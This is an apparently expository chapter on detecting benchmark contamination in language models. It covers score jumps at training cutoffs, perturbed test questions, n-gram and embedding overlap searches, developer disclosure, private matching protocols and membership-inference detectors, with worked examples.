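Scores can decline after a model's training cutoff even when the model has memorised none of the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions about real events that were all settled after the models' cutoffs, so none of the outcomes could have been in their training data. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. A model's training data contains a good deal of information about the months before its cutoff, and this information becomes less useful as time passes. This should affect mathematics problems much less than forecasts.

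Knowledge goes stale gradually, whereas memorised answers stop at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore look for a jump in a short window around that date, and compare the model with others that have no cutoff there:

jump = lead just before the cutoff − lead just after it

where the lead is the model's score minus the average score of the comparison models. Subtracting their scores removes changes in difficulty that affect all the models alike.

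On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated problems from programming contests, GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. This is good evidence of contamination, and it doesn't require uncontaminated comparison models. The comparison models had cutoffs in 2025, so they had probably seen problems from both sides of the date, and their contamination cancels out.

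The evidence on newer models is weaker. Zhang and Stadie compared the forecasts of four models with 2025 cutoffs against those of other companies' models and found no significant jump. One of the four, GPT-5.5, did show a jump at its December 2025 cutoff when they compared it with forecasts that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini had made before the outcomes were known. The jump was 0.078 on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). This is roughly the gain from giving 90% instead of 70% to events that then happen. But only 60 of the questions in the window fell before the cutoff.

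Steady performance across the training cutoff does not prove that a model is uncontaminated. *Test of Time* (2025) finds no general drop after the cutoff on questions written by a language model. Zhang and Stadie suggest that rewriting makes memorised text less useful, so contamination of the source material no longer causes a visible drop at the cutoff.

### Tests that keep adding questions

MathArena, the platform that Balunovic and colleagues started, runs models on new mathematics contests, usually within hours or days of each contest. By May 2026 the easier contests could no longer separate the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives these results for GPT-5.5, then the strongest model on the platform:

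| Test | Number of problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, short answers | 30 | 97% |
| HMMT February 2026, short answers | 33 | 97% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026, proofs | 6 | 98% |
| ArXivMath, short answers to research questions | 103 | 74% |
| ArXivLean, computer-checked proofs of research results | 41 | 17% |

If GPT-5.5's stated cutoff is right, all of these problems appeared after it, so memorised solutions are a poor explanation for the high scores, though training on older contests could still have helped. The platform now relies more on research questions, which it adds monthly from new papers. A language model drafts these questions and a person checks them, so the finding in *Test of Time* applies here too, and scores that stayed flat across dates would be weak evidence about contamination.

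New questions do not stay new for long. The agent-training paper *USA* (September 2026) still uses the version of LiveCodeBench whose problems end in April 2025, so a model with a 2026 training cutoff could have trained on all of them. Answers to a recent contest may also be online by the time of the test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) criticises the original LiveCodeBench for not preventing models with web access from looking up answers. For this reason, MathArena does not allow web search on its research questions.

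### Seven versions of one problem

Altering old questions needs no calendar. The textbook problem about the farmer's apples can be changed in several ways:

| What changes | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A farmer packs 7 crates with 24 apples each, then sells 50 apples. How many apples are left? | 118 |
| Names | A florist fills 7 buckets with 24 tulips each, then sells 50 tulips. How many tulips are left? | 118 |
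| Wording | Seven crates hold 24 apples apiece. What is the farmer's remaining stock after a sale of 50 apples? | 118 |
| Order | A farmer sells 50 apples. They come from 7 crates that held 24 apples each. How many apples are left? | 118 |
| Numbers | A farmer packs 8 crates with 23 apples each, then sells 60 apples. How many apples are left? | 124 |
| Irrelevant detail | A farmer packs 7 crates with 24 apples each, then sells 50 apples, 5 of them rather small. How many apples are left? | 118 |
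| Required reasoning | A farmer packs 7 crates with 24 apples each after selling 50 apples. How many apples did the farmer have at first? | 218 |

A model that has memorised "118" could get the second, third and fourth versions right without doing any arithmetic. It would get the version with new numbers wrong, because 118 is no longer the answer. A model that has memorised the method (multiply, then subtract) would still get that version right, but it would get the last one wrong, because the method gives 118 and the farmer started with 218.

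Wrong answers are often more informative than the score. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that changes one number in a problem the model can solve and checks whether the model still gives the old answer. A weak model could make many different mistakes on the version with 8 crates, so it would be unlikely to keep giving the original answer, 118, by chance.

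A fair alteration should also keep the difficulty about the same. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) sets out rules for altering logic puzzles. The change should be small, the same principle should still solve the puzzle, and the new puzzle should have exactly one solution, which differs from the old one.

### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the 100 originals and the 5,000 new versions.

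| Model | Originals | New versions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | −0.6 |

Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, and argue more broadly that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

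The statistics don't support such a broad conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. They concede that their results would not be significant under a test that allows for this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a method that lets each question have its own difficulty, and found a significant change in score for only 8.

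The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

With 7 crates of 24 apples and 50 sold, the apple problem has γ = log₁₀ 7 + log₁₀ 24 + log₁₀ 50 ≈ 3.9. With 47 crates of 386 apples and 5,950 sold, γ is about 8.0. The method is the same, but the model now has to subtract 5,950 from 18,142 correctly to get 12,192. After adjustment for γ, the drop was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models.

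They also had the models write short programs to do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop disappeared, which suggests that its difficulty was with calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence of reliance on training data in 2 of 20 models, although it seemed at first to show a general weakness. The other models may have memorised questions too, but this test can't detect this.

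### MATH-Perturb: changing the required reasoning

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public set of competition problems, and made two altered versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version, but a small edit to the text makes it fail on the hard version. Both versions have a different answer from the original problem. Twelve doctoral students made the alterations, and a second annotator checked each answer.

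One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This requires three consecutive seats with the second presenter in the middle, which has a one-in-three chance once the three are seated together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of its failures it had reduced the problem to the original one.

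| Model | Originals | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard versions of the questions than on the originals. But the hard versions need more advanced methods by design, so even a model that had never seen MATH would do somewhat worse on them. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and about 25% of Claude's to memorisation. Their definition of memorisation includes using a familiar technique where it doesn't apply, which is much broader than remembering a test question.

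MATH has one part meant for training and one for testing, and comparing them separates memory from difficulty rather well for MetaMath-13B. After the simple change, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Harder arithmetic would have lowered both scores. After the hard change, o1-mini fell 15 points on the training problems and 17 on the test problems, so there is no sign that familiarity with the training problems caused its drop. However, both parts are public, and o1-mini may have seen both.

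Newer models lose fewer points on the hard versions. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the simple versions and 84% of the hard ones for the 115 problems from the test part. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier model of similar size, lost 30 points between the same two sets in Huang and colleagues' tests. Most of that improvement probably comes from greater ability, because the hard versions need methods that a model can't recall from the originals.

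### Drops that have nothing to do with memory

Some models are brittle, meaning that small changes to a question can cause errors even on problems that were not in their training data. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment that added a misleading detail to questions from a graduate economics exam without changing the answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 points, both in models that reason at length by default and in those that don't. Memorised answers would still have been correct, so pure recall would, if anything, have made the drop smaller.

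Accuracy on altered questions can also fall because a model refuses to answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 that had been altered in 13 ways, some of which distort the text itself. Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It also fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mainly because the model refused to answer. The models did fairly well when the meaning was changed and badly when the text was scrambled or visually encoded, which suggests that much of the drop came from difficulty reading the questions.

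Newly written and altered questions can also be faulty. For example, a template that fills in 2 crates of 24 apples and a sale of 50 leaves the farmer with minus 2 apples. To avoid this, Mirzadeh and colleagues set conditions on the numbers, reviewed ten random versions of each template by hand and re-examined any question that fewer than two models got right. Faults are common enough to affect scores. *REALHOP* (2026), a test of multi-step questions, reviewed a sample of 80 and removed 7 as ambiguous or invalid. If 7 in 80 altered questions had wrong answer keys and the originals had none, a perfect model would score almost 9 percentage points lower on the altered questions.

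### Controls

Testing people on both the original and altered versions helps to measure how much harder the altered questions are. If people also lose 10 points, difficulty alone can explain a model's 10-point drop. But people and models find different things hard. Few people would struggle with an apple problem in scrambled letters once they had worked out how the letters were scrambled, and a calculator makes large numbers easy for them.

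Models older than the public questions can serve as clean references here too, but, as with GSM1k, they are often too weak for a fair comparison.

A more direct control is to make the same changes to fresh problems, which the tested model has never seen in either version:

excess drop = drop on old questions − drop on fresh questions

Suppose a model solves 90% of a textbook's problems and 80% of the same problems with new numbers. It also solves 85% of a set of newly written problems and 79% of those same problems with new numbers. The drops are 10 and 6 points, so 6 points of the textbook drop probably reflect harder arithmetic or brittleness, and at most about 4 reflect memory. With 500 questions in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 6.5 points if the groups are treated as independent. Comparing each problem with its own altered version would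 reduce the margin. The newly written problems also have to be about as hard as the textbook's.

As with a matched private set, none of these controls detects overlap that helps equally with all the versions.

### Dating and altering private material

A company can use its version-control history to date each line of its private code. It can then compute a base model's log-loss on private and public code from each month. Suppose the loss on public code rises from 0.70 to 0.80 at the training cutoff while the loss on private code stays at 0.80. The model has then seen some of the public code, and there is no sign that it has seen the private code. If the private loss also rose at the cutoff, from 0.74 to 0.80, the company should look for a leak or for similar code that had been published. It can publish both loss curves without releasing its code.

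The company can also alter its code, for instance by renaming functions and changing constants, and measure how much the model's loss rises. Odd names make any code harder to predict, so the company needs to make the same changes to files written after the training cutoff for comparison. A larger rise on the older files would suggest that the model has memorized them.

The imaginary teachers could turn their 500 questions into templates and generate new numbers for every test. If they send one version to a commercial model, the provider's servers will hold a near copy of every later version. It is therefore safer to reserve some templates for models they can run on their own computer and to replace the others regularly. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test in obscure programming languages, commits to at least 40 new private problems every six months and publishes no results for individual private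 problems. Forty problems can reveal a large leak but not a small one, because the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 15 points.

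## Searching the training data for overlapping text

Anyone who has a model's training text can search it directly, without having to infer its contents from the model's answers as testers do when they date or alter questions. The usual method looks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both a test item and the training text.

### The search, step by step

A basic search has five steps:

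1. Normalise both texts, for instance by putting them in lower case and deleting punctuation, so that a difference in formatting doesn't hide a match.
2. Break each test item into all its runs of n words. The teachers' library question has 19 words, so with n = 8 it has 12 runs: words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9 and so on.
3. Store these runs in an index, a table in which a computer can look up any run almost instantly.
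4. Go through the training text and look up each of its runs in the index.
5. Score each test item by how much of it matched. Items that reach a threshold count as overlapping, and the rest form the clean subset.

Indexing the test is easier than indexing the training text, because the teachers' 500 questions have only about 6,000 runs, while a training corpus can have trillions. But researchers can reuse an index of the corpus for any number of tests. *What's in my big data?* describes tools for indexing a corpus and applies them to ten English corpora, including those used to train the models T5 and Pythia.

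*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of the score in step 5. Suppose the training text contains the library question with "bookcases" in place of "shelves". The last 14 words are the same, and so are 7 of the 12 runs. A yes-or-no score marks the question as overlapping, because one shared run is enough. The share of runs that match is 7/12, or 58%, and the share of words that fall in a matching run is 14/19, or 74%. A threshold of 80% of words, which the paper uses for heavy overlap, would not flag this near copy.

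### Choosing n

If a single shared run is enough to flag an item, the choice of n decides which of these training texts would count as a match for the library question:

| Training text | Longest shared run | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 19 words | Match | Match | Match |
| "Bookcases" for "shelves" | 14 words | Match | Match | Match |
| Also "loans out" for "lends out" | 8 words | Match | Match | Missed |
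| "Mia had 12 books and gave away 5. How many books are left?" | 5 words | False match | No match | No match |
| The textbook's apple problem | 2 words | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If a search looks for shared runs of n words, setting n = 5 counts every problem that ends "How many books are left?" as a copy. Changing two words is enough to hide a copy when n = 13. The apple problem shares only pairs of words with the library question, such as "with 24" and "how many", so finding it would require n = 2, which would flag nearly every word problem.

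Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared values of n from 8 to 20 on 13 benchmarks and found that searches with n above 8 missed overlap that seemed to raise scores. They counted tokens, so their runs are rather shorter than the same number of words. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 68% of the items had some match at n = 8 and 34% at n = 10. Short runs also produced meaningless matches, such as "a mosaic with chips of" in a mathematics problem, so they raised the threshold separately for each model and benchmark.

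One recommended method scores each item by its longest single match in the training data. Otherwise, stock phrases scattered over many unrelated documents can give an item a high score. With this method, overlap appeared to affect results on 10 of the 13 benchmarks, including three mathematics and programming tests where the other scores showed no effect.

Even a good score leaves doubtful cases. One GSM8K question involves 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest training text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The match covers little of the question, but only the two largest of the four Llama models that Singh and colleagues tested answered it correctly. Singh and colleagues think the match is unlikely to be false, though larger models also answer more questions correctly without help from memory.

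### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search by embeddings compares the list u of a test item with the list v of each training passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v)/(|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The apple problem and the library question would probably score high, even though they share no run of three words. Translations and summaries, which n-gram searches also miss, can score high too. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data this way.

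Embedding a full training corpus takes considerable computation and storage. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens, cut into passages of 250 tokens, makes 80 billion passages, and a model has to process every one. At 1,000 numbers per passage and 2 bytes per number, the embeddings take up 160 terabytes, about twice as much as the text. Singh and colleagues tried a less demanding version, with compressed embeddings, on part of a corpus. It could find similar passages but missed too many.

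High similarity is also harder to interpret than a shared run of words. The version of the apple problem in which the farmer packs the crates after selling 50 apples would score nearly as high as a true paraphrase, although its answer is 218 instead of 118. Interpretation is even harder for factual questions, as Singh and colleagues point out, because a model can answer them only if the fact appeared in its training text. A passage that mentions the fact in passing is ordinary learning material, but it may score as high as a leaked copy of the question. A person or another language model therefore has to read the most similar pairs and judge them.

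### GPT-3's audit

A list of overlapping items doesn't show whether they affected the score. To find out, testers compare the model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean subset:

estimated gain = full score − clean score

The best-known early example is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI tried to delete training text that shared a 13-word run with any of GPT-3's tests, but a bug left some of it in, especially in long documents such as books. Training the model again would have cost too much, so the researchers measured how the remaining overlap affected the results. For each benchmark, they chose a run length based on its shorter items, usually between 8 and 13 words, and counted an item as overlapping if it shared even one run of that length with the training data.

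This strict rule flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed on the clean subset. A few results, with scores out of 100, show how differently the comparison can turn out:

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Full score | Flagged items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| RACE-m (school reading exams) | 25% | 58.5 | 53.0 | 60.4 |
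| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 99% | 44.3 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Only 38 of QuAC's 7,353 items were clean, too few to say much. Brown and colleagues found that the documents matching DROP contained only its passages, without the questions or answers. GPT-3 gets the passage during the test anyway, so having read it before is little help, even though DROP looks like the worst case of inflation. LAMBADA had a good deal of real contamination, but it had almost no effect. GPT-3 did 7 points worse on the flagged part of RACE-m, which memorisation can't explain, so either the flagged questions were harder or GPT-3 did worse on them by chance.

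It matters which part of a test item matched. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates items whose question appeared alone in web pages from the training period from those whose question appeared with the answer. Contamination did not raise scores uniformly, and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the models had no consistent advantage on the contaminated items.

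### When the overlapping questions are easier

The PIQA result was the hardest to interpret. GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on the flagged items than on the clean ones, with a margin of error of about 3.4, so chance is a poor explanation. But a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise far less, showed a similar drop on the clean subset. Brown and colleagues suspected that the items people had adapted from web pages were simply easier, but they could not prove it and marked the result with an asterisk.

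A clean reference model can correct for this, as it does for a matched private set. Suppose a search flags 100 of the 500 questions in a public test, and the tested model has trained on those 100 but the reference model has not.

| | 100 flagged questions | 400 clean questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Reference model | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

The tested model's full score is 74%, so the raw estimate is that overlap added 74 − 70 = 4 points. But the reference model also does 12 points better on the flagged questions, and it has never seen them. That leaves 20 − 12 = 8 points that overlap might explain. The flagged questions are a fifth of the test, so the effect on the full score is

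0.2 × (20 − 12) = 1.6 points

and the raw estimate was two and a half times too high.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because it combines the chance variation in four scores instead of two. If the scores are independent, the margin of error on the 8 points is about 12 points, so even this apparently clear case could be due to chance. The correction also assumes that easier questions help both models equally, as does subtracting an average public–private gap.

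The smaller GPT-3 model was an imperfect reference because it was trained on the same corpus. It might have memorised some of the same items, so subtracting its drop could remove part of the real effect. A model trained on a corpus without the flagged items would be a better reference.

Singh and colleagues argue that audits like GPT-3's found little effect partly because they required long runs of matching text, which missed real overlap, and used low thresholds, which let in false matches. With their own settings, the estimated gain for the largest Llama 1 model was 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. However, they chose the score and threshold that showed a gain most clearly for each model and benchmark, which tends to favour large estimates, and they did not subtract a reference model's difference. They acknowledge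 that a search tuned this way can pick out easy questions. This seems especially likely on BIG-Bench Hard, because questions from one easy task often share a template and would be flagged together. The 25 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate, while GPT-3's near-zero differences are probably too low.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely run these searches, because most developers keep their training data secret. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer who publishes scores on public tests should also publish either the training data or statistics on its overlap with those tests. They compare reporting overlap to reporting the confidence intervals that statisticians expect with an estimate. Their survey covered one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024.

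Nine of the 30 models met the standard set by Zhang, Klyman and colleagues. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Apple's model and Writer's Palmyra) reported the overlap and how they had measured it. Alibaba, Apple and Writer supplied some of this information only after the researchers wrote to them. The standard was lenient, since the researchers didn't assess whether the methods were any good.

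The methods differ so much that the figures are hard to compare. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each test item and looked for them in the training data. The library question has 74 characters without its spaces and punctuation. If the training text contained it with "bookcases" for "shelves", only 6 of the 25 possible strings would match, so three random picks would find the copy only slightly more than half the time. Alibaba looked for matching runs of 13 tokens for Qwen2, and Meta looked for runs of 8 for Llama 3.1. Apple filtered its training text against 12 of the 24 benchmarks it reported, but left in common phrases.

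The percentage of a test flagged as overlapping with the training data shows little by itself about how much the overlap affected the score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's search flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, with virtually no estimated effect on the score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the search flagged so much that Meta could not make a good estimate of the effect.

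Zhang, Klyman and colleagues also tried to get developers to use one shared script. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but wider adoption failed because developers lacked incentives. A developer that reports overlap makes its own scores look worse than those of a competitor that reports nothing. A warning about a whole benchmark, such as OpenAI's February 2026 warning about SWE-bench Verified, is useful, but readers can't use it to work out how much to discount one model's score compared with another's.

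Outsiders without access to the training corpus can search the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flags MMLU questions whose text turns up in a public web search, then compares accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions. But a model's training data may omit pages that the search finds and include books and purchased material that no search engine covers. The teachers could not use this method safely, because they would have to type their secret questions into the search engine.

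### Reworded GPQA questions in an open dataset

When training data is public, outsiders can find test questions in it, as happened in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model that a German consortium built with government funding. Its later pretraining data included QA-base, a published collection of questions that the team had made by rewording the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, outsiders reading QA-base noticed reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German. The team checked and confirmed the overlap.

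Many benchmarks have separate training and test sets, but GPQA has only test questions, which its publishers had put in a single file with the hosting site's default label, "train". The team's program selected files by label, so it added the whole test to the training data. A wider check found the same error with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Soofi S's developers had not reported scores on those benchmarks, but named them so that nobody else would mistake a high score for ability.

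The training curve had not revealed the problem. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, climbed gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the stage of training that included QA-base. Its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same stage, so an 11-point rise looked normal. The curve cannot show how much of the rise came from the reworded questions. The obvious way to find out would be to repeat the stage without them.

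The team withdrew its GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for all the models in its comparison and released a corrected dataset. It now selects benchmark files from a list checked against each benchmark's original publication, and screens its training data for n-gram overlap with its tests. The list would have prevented this incident, but the n-gram screen probably would not have, because rewording breaks up shared runs of words and the German versions would have almost none. A search by meaning or a curious reader has a better chance of catching material like QA-base.

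### When one party has the corpus and another the test

People could find the GPQA questions because both the training data and the test were public. With a private test, the teachers have the questions and the developer has the training data, and neither wants to show theirs to the other.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues designed a procedure for a secret corpus and a public test. The developer runs a script that scores each test item for overlap, and an outside group turns the scores into statistics for the whole test. Almost all the developers they dealt with would share scores for single items if these didn't reveal which items they were or what text had matched. For a test that is private as well, there are several possible arrangements:

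| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the test's owner learns | Overlap it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over the test | The questions | Whatever the developer reports | Any kind a search can find |
| Handing over an index of the corpus | Nothing | Which runs match, and potentially much of the corpus | Shared runs of words |
| Sending plain hashes of the test | Matching runs, and any others it can guess | Whatever the developer reports | Shared runs of words |
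| Matching with secret keys | The number of runs | Which runs match | Shared runs of words |

Giving the developer the test is the simplest arrangement, and the only one in the table that allows a search by meaning. The teachers can hold back their answer key, but their questions would no longer be private from the developer, the organisation best placed to train on them. A secure enclave could run the search without showing either side the other's material, if the developer were willing to load its corpus.

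An index would let the teachers search on their own computer. OpenAI used a compact kind of index, the Bloom filter, when it checked GPT-2. A Bloom filter never misses a run that is present, but it sometimes reports a match for one that is absent. At about 14 bits per run, this happens for one absent run in a thousand. An index of 20 trillion runs would then take about 36 terabytes, and the teachers could expect about 6 false matches among their 6,000 runs.

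Developers have good reason to refuse to share an index of their training data. Anyone who has the index can check whether a particular text, such as a novel, was in the data. They can also use it to rebuild passages. Someone who knows seven consecutive words of a passage can try the 100 most likely next words and use the index to rule out most of the wrong ones. They then drop the first word, add the new one, and repeat.

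Plain hashes would protect the teachers' questions only weakly. A hash function turns each run into a short fingerprint that cannot be directly reversed, so the teachers could send fingerprints of their 6,000 runs for the developer to compare with fingerprints of its own text. But neighbouring runs share all but one of their words, which lets the developer recover a question one word at a time. Suppose the developer's corpus contains the last eight words of the library question. One fingerprint matches, so the developer knows those eight words. It can then put each of 50,000 common words in front of the first seven, hash the results and see which one is on the teachers' list. Eleven such steps, or at most 550,000 guesses, recover the entire question, and an ordinary laptop can do this in about a second. Even without a match, the developer could guess the ending. Trying every combination of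 1,000 numbers and 10,000 nouns in place of "50" and "books" in "out 50 books how many books are left" takes only 10 million attempts.

Sending only non-overlapping blocks, such as words 1 to 8 and 9 to 16, prevents the word-by-word attack but misses more near copies. For example, the version with both "bookcases" and "loans out" matches neither block. Sending separate blocks also doesn't prevent an attacker from guessing stock endings.

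A stronger method, a form of private set intersection, adds a secret key on each side. Let h(x) be the hash of a run x, treated as a number. The teachers choose a secret number a and the developer a secret number b, and they do all the arithmetic modulo a large prime:

1. The teachers send h(x)^a for each of their runs.
2. The developer raises each value to the power b and returns h(x)^(ab).
3. The teachers undo their own power a, which leaves h(x)^b.
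4. They look this up in a list of h(y)^b that the developer has made from every run y in its corpus.

The developer cannot test guesses about the questions because it doesn't know a. Without b, the teachers can look up only as many runs in the corpus as the developer agrees to process. Preparing the developer's list takes the most computation. If a processor core can compute 10,000 powers a second, 20 trillion runs would take 1,000 cores about three weeks, but the developer could reuse the list for other private tests.

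The teachers would still have to trust that the list covers the whole corpus, including the data for later training. They could partly check this by including a few hundred runs from well-known web pages that any large corpus would contain. If those didn't match, the list would be incomplete. If they did, the developer could still have left out a purchased set of word problems, which is where a copy of the library question would most likely be.

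## Testing the model for memorised text

Outsiders can look for traces of a text in a model without access to its training data. They can measure the probabilities the model gives to the text, or show it part of the text and see whether it produces the rest. These tests are possible even if a developer leaves a purchased set of word problems out of the list it prepares for the teachers, because it cannot easily remove the problems from a model that has already trained on them.

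### Looking at the least likely words

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's log-loss on the text. Training lowers the loss on the texts it includes, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was among them. But the loss is also low on any predictable text. Any competent model can easily predict "How many books are left?", whether or not the library question was in its training data.

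Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K%, which ignores the easy words. Their idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that training on the text makes those words less surprising. The tester calculates the log probability of every token, keeps the k% of tokens with the lowest values, and averages them:

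Min-K% = (1/E) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

where the sum runs over the E least likely tokens only. A score closer to zero suggests that the model has seen the text. Shi and colleagues tried five values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20.

The library question begins "A library fills 7 shelves with 24 books each," which might make ten tokens, counting the comma. With k = 20, the score uses only the two least likely tokens. For a model that has never seen the question, these could be "library" with a probability of 0.01 and "fills" with 0.02, so the score is (−4.61 − 3.91)/2 = −4.26. For a model that has trained on the question, the two lowest probabilities might both be 0.10, which gives −2.30. The tester then has to choose a threshold between "seen" and "unseen" using texts whose status is already known.

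*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% still tends to misclassify unseen text as training data when the text is made of common words, because even the least likely words in such a text are fairly likely.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with the alternatives the model was considering at that point:

token score = (ln p − μ)/σ

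Here p is the probability of the actual token, μ is the average log probability of a token drawn from the model's predicted distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of that log probability. As before, the tester averages the lowest k% of the scores.

Suppose the vocabulary has only ten tokens and the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. If the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely one, and its Min-K%++ score is +2.0. If one other token has a probability of 0.72 and the rest have 0.01 each, the actual token is no longer the most likely, and its score is −0.6. Min-K% scores the token the same in both cases. However, Min-K%++ needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

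Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, on two benchmarks:

| Detector | WikiMIA, 128-token texts | MIMIR, average |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| Min-K% | 69.5% | 55.2% |
| Min-K%++ | 70.7% | 57.0% |

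On WikiMIA the detectors seem moderately useful, and with another model, LLaMA 13B, Min-K%++ reached 83.9%. On MIMIR they do little better than guessing.

### Detectors that recognise dates

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia pages about events after 1 January 2023, which could not have been in the models' training data, and 394 much older pages, which probably were. As a result, the two sets of pages also differ in the years they cover.

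Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building "blind" classifiers, which do not use a language model. On WikiMIA, a rule based only on the latest date mentioned in a text found 52.3% of the pages seen in training while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. A classifier based on which words occur found 94.7%, whereas the best published detector, which did use a language model, found 43.2%. On each of the eight datasets they tested, a blind classifier beat the best published result.

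Choosing texts from neighbouring months did not fully solve the problem. In one dataset of research papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain either "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a term from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

A difference in dates can also make a detector look more capable than it is. Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the WikiMIA pages and found that Min-K% worked almost as well, with an AUROC of 74% on both versions for LLaMA 65B. This could mean that Min-K% recognises reworded training text, but one would expect about the same result from a detector that responded to the period, because rewording a page about a 2014 election doesn't change the election's date.

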